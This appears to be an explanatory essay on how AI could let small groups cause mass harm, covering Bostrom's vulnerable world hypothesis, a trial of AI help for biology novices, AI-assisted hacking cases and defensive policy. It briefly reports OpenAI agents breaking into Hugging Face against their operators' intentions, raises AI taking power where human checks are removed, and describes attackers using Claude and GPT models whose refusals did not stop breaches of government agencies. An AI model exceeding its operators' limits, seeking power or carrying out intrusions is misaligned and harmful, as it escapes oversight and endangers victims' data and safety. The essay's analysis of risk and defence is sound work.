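The plotters might also be unable to trust their own systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so against their operators' intentions. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it easy for AI with other goals to take power, because the plotters would have removed the people who could check it. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it also adds to the danger for everyone else.

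Giving more organisations access to the most capable AI makes a monopoly of power less likely, but it also increases the number of people who could misuse or leak it. Sharing it only with a few courts, legislatures and independent auditors would limit that risk, provided that the leaders they scrutinise don't choose them.

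## What small groups can do with AI

The danger of giving more people access to advanced AI depends on how much harm a few of them could do with it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than good policy.

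Bostrom's main example is an imaginary version of nuclear history. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a little glass had been enough to make one. Other physicists would have had the same idea, so Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

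Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He calls the present world "semi-anarchic" for three reasons: the police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, states have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

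That last point is an argument about large numbers. If *N* people are able to carry out an attack, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *p* is one in a million (an invented figure). With a thousand able people, the chance of an attack is 0.1 percent a year. With a million it is 63 percent, and with ten million an attack is almost certain.

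The damage from each attack also matters. Bostrom imagines a nuclear device that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could release a germ that killed billions, one successful attack would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

The formula assumes that people with the ability are as likely as anyone else to have the motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* suggests that they are less likely. It quotes the researcher David Manheim, who says that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and adds that those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. This could explain why biological attacks have been so rare. It is also why Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that AI could give the ability to people who already have the motive.

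Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are doing more damage over time with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because his argument concerns a technology that may not exist yet.

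### Why mass destruction has stayed out of reach

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to secret information tried to design a nuclear bomb. After about two and a half years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

Building a nuclear bomb took a huge industrial effort, even for a country that knew it was possible and how the Americans had done it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and spent far more on factories than on research. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States. Spies helped, but Bostrom says the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no other kind of group has ever had one.

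Design is an obstacle as well as production. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. The designers they interviewed had learned it over years of working beside experienced colleagues. Countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States had to work out much of it again, even when they had information from earlier projects. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if nobody designed or tested nuclear weapons for a generation, the skill could die out and the weapons would be partly "uninvented".

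Nobody had to make the Nth Country Experiment's weapon design work, so the experiment is weak evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge. Stronger evidence is that several states did rebuild the skill of making nuclear weapons. The need for tacit knowledge can delay a determined state for years without stopping it. It is a more serious obstacle for a small group, which has fewer specialists to learn from and must usually work in secret.

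The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much can go wrong even for a rich organisation. It had thousands of followers, some with scientific training. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but as far as investigators know, its attacks with them killed nobody. In March 1995 its members used a chemical weapon, releasing a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway that killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. But the plant that was supposed to make the agent in enormous quantities never worked as planned.

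Aum was far larger than the small groups discussed here, so its failures are reassuring. But it is only one case, and some of its failures came from haste and poor organisation, which another group might avoid.

Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, think that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) arranges laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can pick up manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure without missing a step takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

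In their view, the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic skills, which are common. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022 alone. That figure shows that many people have basic skills, but not that those skills are enough to make a weapon. The argument depends on the second claim, and detailed evidence for it would be dangerous to publish.

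### A laboratory trial with novices

If most people are stopped by a lack of knowledge, an AI model might supply it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

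The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that represented steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and had to choose their own materials from a long list.

Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

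The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of that time, but not against a moderate one.

Some of the more detailed results favoured AI. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, which suggested that AI multiplied the chance of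 completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's completion rate was 6.6 percent, so this implies a rate of about 9 percent with AI, with a plausible range of 5 to 15 percent.

Participants in both groups said YouTube helped them most, which makes sense if people learn manual skills best by watching. Those who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

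The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Completing the core tasks therefore would not show that someone could make a weapon. But the trial may also understate what AI can do, because participants had only four hours of training in using the models, could not work on the problem outside the sessions, and used models from mid-2025.

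### Better models since the trial

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a new analysis of the trial's records, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They looked at one task in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, then carry out the work by hand. A computer can do the first part, so AI should have been useful there.

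In their last attempts, only 29 members of the AI group used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The original analysis implies a success rate of 21 percent because it counted all 56 members who had requested the right pieces. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed which pieces they had used.

This suggests that bad advice stopped many people before their lack of manual skill could. Joe Torres, one of the scientists who ran the trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Even among the 29 people who chose correctly, 17 failed, and the 41 percent success rate is probably too high an estimate for everyone because those 29 may also have been better at the manual work.

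Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Novices might therefore benefit more than they did in the earlier trial, but only a new trial can measure how much of the better advice they could turn into results.

Results on computer-based tasks are much more favourable to AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI 28 percent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 percent, according to the Hindustan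 Times. AI models evidently contain much of the written knowledge that novices lack, but the trial shows that this knowledge does not automatically produce results in the laboratory.

Developers have become more cautious about their newer models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that older models such as Claude Opus 4, which was in the trial, could not meaningfully help even a skilled user with dangerous biological research. The company no longer says this of its newer models, and it has restricted a wider range of biology questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work OpenAI's model could do by itself, in a simulation with harmless organisms. An attacker might need much less manual skill if automated laboratories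 became common, and Hong and colleagues say their results do not cover that possibility.

These are risk judgements by the companies that sell the models, and being unable to rule out a danger doesn't show that it exists. Anthropic's published biological cases don't show a small group succeeding either. In one, described in Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for work that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic could not tell whether the aim was a vaccine or a weapon, and blocked the request.

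Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model trained on biological data can design new viruses. Stanford University and the Arc Institute produced 16 that infect bacteria. An attacker would not need a frontier company's budget to run such a model. But the physicists at Livermore also managed the design stage, and an attacker would still have to make the virus and get it to work.

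### Hacking by individuals and small crews

Hacking requires almost no physical production. An attacker can test a program within seconds of writing it and, if it works, copy it for free. AI should therefore help small groups sooner with hacking than with biology, and several cases from 2026 suggest that it has.

The largest of three reported attacks that used AI was on the Mexican government. The security company Gambit investigated it. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies* attributes it to a single attacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes it to a small group. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a second attack, by a beginner. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News,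 2026) describes a third.

| Target | Attacker | AI used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | one person or a small group | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 | nine agencies breached, 195 million identity and tax records taken |
| 14 companies, reported in June 2026 | one beginner | Claude Code and Codex | all 14 breached, no sign of any profit |
| Login credentials, reported in September 2026 | one actor seeking money | several autonomous agents | thousands of credentials taken in under six hours |

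In the Mexican case, Claude generated and carried out about three-quarters of the remote activity. GPT-4.1 turned data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports. Reading so much stolen material would normally take a team of analysts, so AI saved labour after the break-in as well as during it. The models refused some requests, but the refusals did not stop the attack.

The beginner got much less from his attacks. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that investigators found records of more than 1,000 sessions with the two coding tools. He had used the same copy of Claude to improve his CV, which contained his real name. He also reached a machine connected to about $4 million in bitcoin but could not take the money. AI gave him access to companies he could not have breached alone, but not the judgement to profit from it or stay hidden.

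*AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) lists other operations from Anthropic's September report, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools. Otto goes too far in writing that AI has removed the skill advantage of hackers who work for states. The number of victims is evidence of how much a small crew can do, but not of how well it would do against a carefully defended target. States also have spies, money and the power to protect their hackers from arrest. Anthropic calls its cases notable rather than typical.

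None of this required the best model available. Mint reports that the attackers in Anthropic's cases used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more powerful Fable or Mythos models was an attempt at distillation. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and was well behind the best models by the time of the Mexican attack.

The named models were all closed, but the attackers may not have needed a closed model. By mid-2026 an open-weight model had matched Claude Opus 4.5 in one of AISI's simulated network attacks, so an attacker could probably have used it for similar work. Published cases probably understate the use of open-weight models. Anthropic can search its customers' conversations for signs of crime, but when a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private machine, nobody keeps a log to search.

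### Whether defenders gain in time

Defenders can use AI too, and the largest organisations can use more of it. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the largest developers. Defenders could use these models to find and repair weaknesses before smaller attackers have models good enough to exploit them.

Suppose an organisation has 100 systems, each with an independent 1 percent chance of containing a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The probability that at least one system has such a weakness is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. If defenders use AI to reduce the chance per system to 0.1 percent, that probability falls to about 10 percent. An attacker would still need only one vulnerable system, but would be much less likely to find one.

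A program that nobody changes also has a limited number of flaws. Once defenders have fixed them all, even a more capable attacker has none left to find. Fogelson and colleagues would call this a bounded problem. But companies keep adding code, and AI has helped them add it faster than people can review it.

The main doubt is whether organisations will repair flaws soon enough. If open-weight models are four months behind the frontier, a company that repairs a flaw within a month of its discovery has at least three months to spare, while a hospital that takes nine months is exposed for five. Large technology companies may become safer while small firms, town councils and schools become easier targets, even though the same tools are available to all of them.

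The head start also disappears if attackers can rent the strongest models on the day they go on sale. The Mexican attackers used commercial products. Safeguards can also hinder defenders, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into each person. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may keep a large advantage in biology even when defenders have better models. But attackers also have to produce something physical, and large organisations are much better at production than small groups. Spending on vaccine factories and disease monitoring before an attack could shorten the delay in responding.

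### What each case implies for policy

If defenders can act in time, the best policy is to give them a head start. Developers would test new models for dangerous abilities, tell governments what they found and let trusted defenders use the strongest versions first. OpenAI's restrictions on the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra follow this pattern. Once the main weaknesses are fixed, wider access does less harm, and open-weight models help defenders who cannot get support elsewhere.

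If defenders would be too late even with a head start, governments have to slow the spread of the capability. They could ask developers not to publish the weights of certain models, since a release can't be undone. Fogelson and colleagues point out that supervising a few wealthy developers works only while no one else has the capability. If cheap models eventually gain it too, a government would need many more people to cooperate, or a way to enforce its rules through the hardware.

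AI companies' own restrictions are useful but unreliable. Anthropic banned the accounts behind its biological cases. But *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Strict filters also stop scientists working on vaccines.

Controls on physical materials work whichever AI model an attacker uses, though they can do nothing about hacking. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine to make it, and that some laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in the autumn of 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Such rules fit the history of weapons, which were usually harder to produce than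 to design.

RAND recommends combining restricted access to models, screening of orders for materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response, because any one of these protections can fail. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is supposed to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon and to speed up work on medicines and vaccines.

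Bostrom doubts that targeted measures would be enough against every black ball. He considers four general responses: restricting technological development, ensuring that few people have destructive motives, much more effective policing, and effective global government. He sees limited promise in the first two. He argues that governments would need to watch everybody all the time to stop every small group from using an easily made weapon of mass destruction, and that in some scenarios they would have to start before anyone invented the weapon.

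Such a system would be dangerous because whoever controlled it could use it against political opponents or to prepare an AI-enabled coup. Hanson adds that laws designed around extreme and unlikely cases tend to be bad. The evidence so far also gives little support for such a drastic measure. Small crews have used AI to steal data on a large scale, but no known group has used it to cause mass deaths, and the only randomised laboratory trial described here found no clear benefit to novices. Screening DNA orders and repairing software faster would be worth doing even if Bostrom's hypothesis is false.
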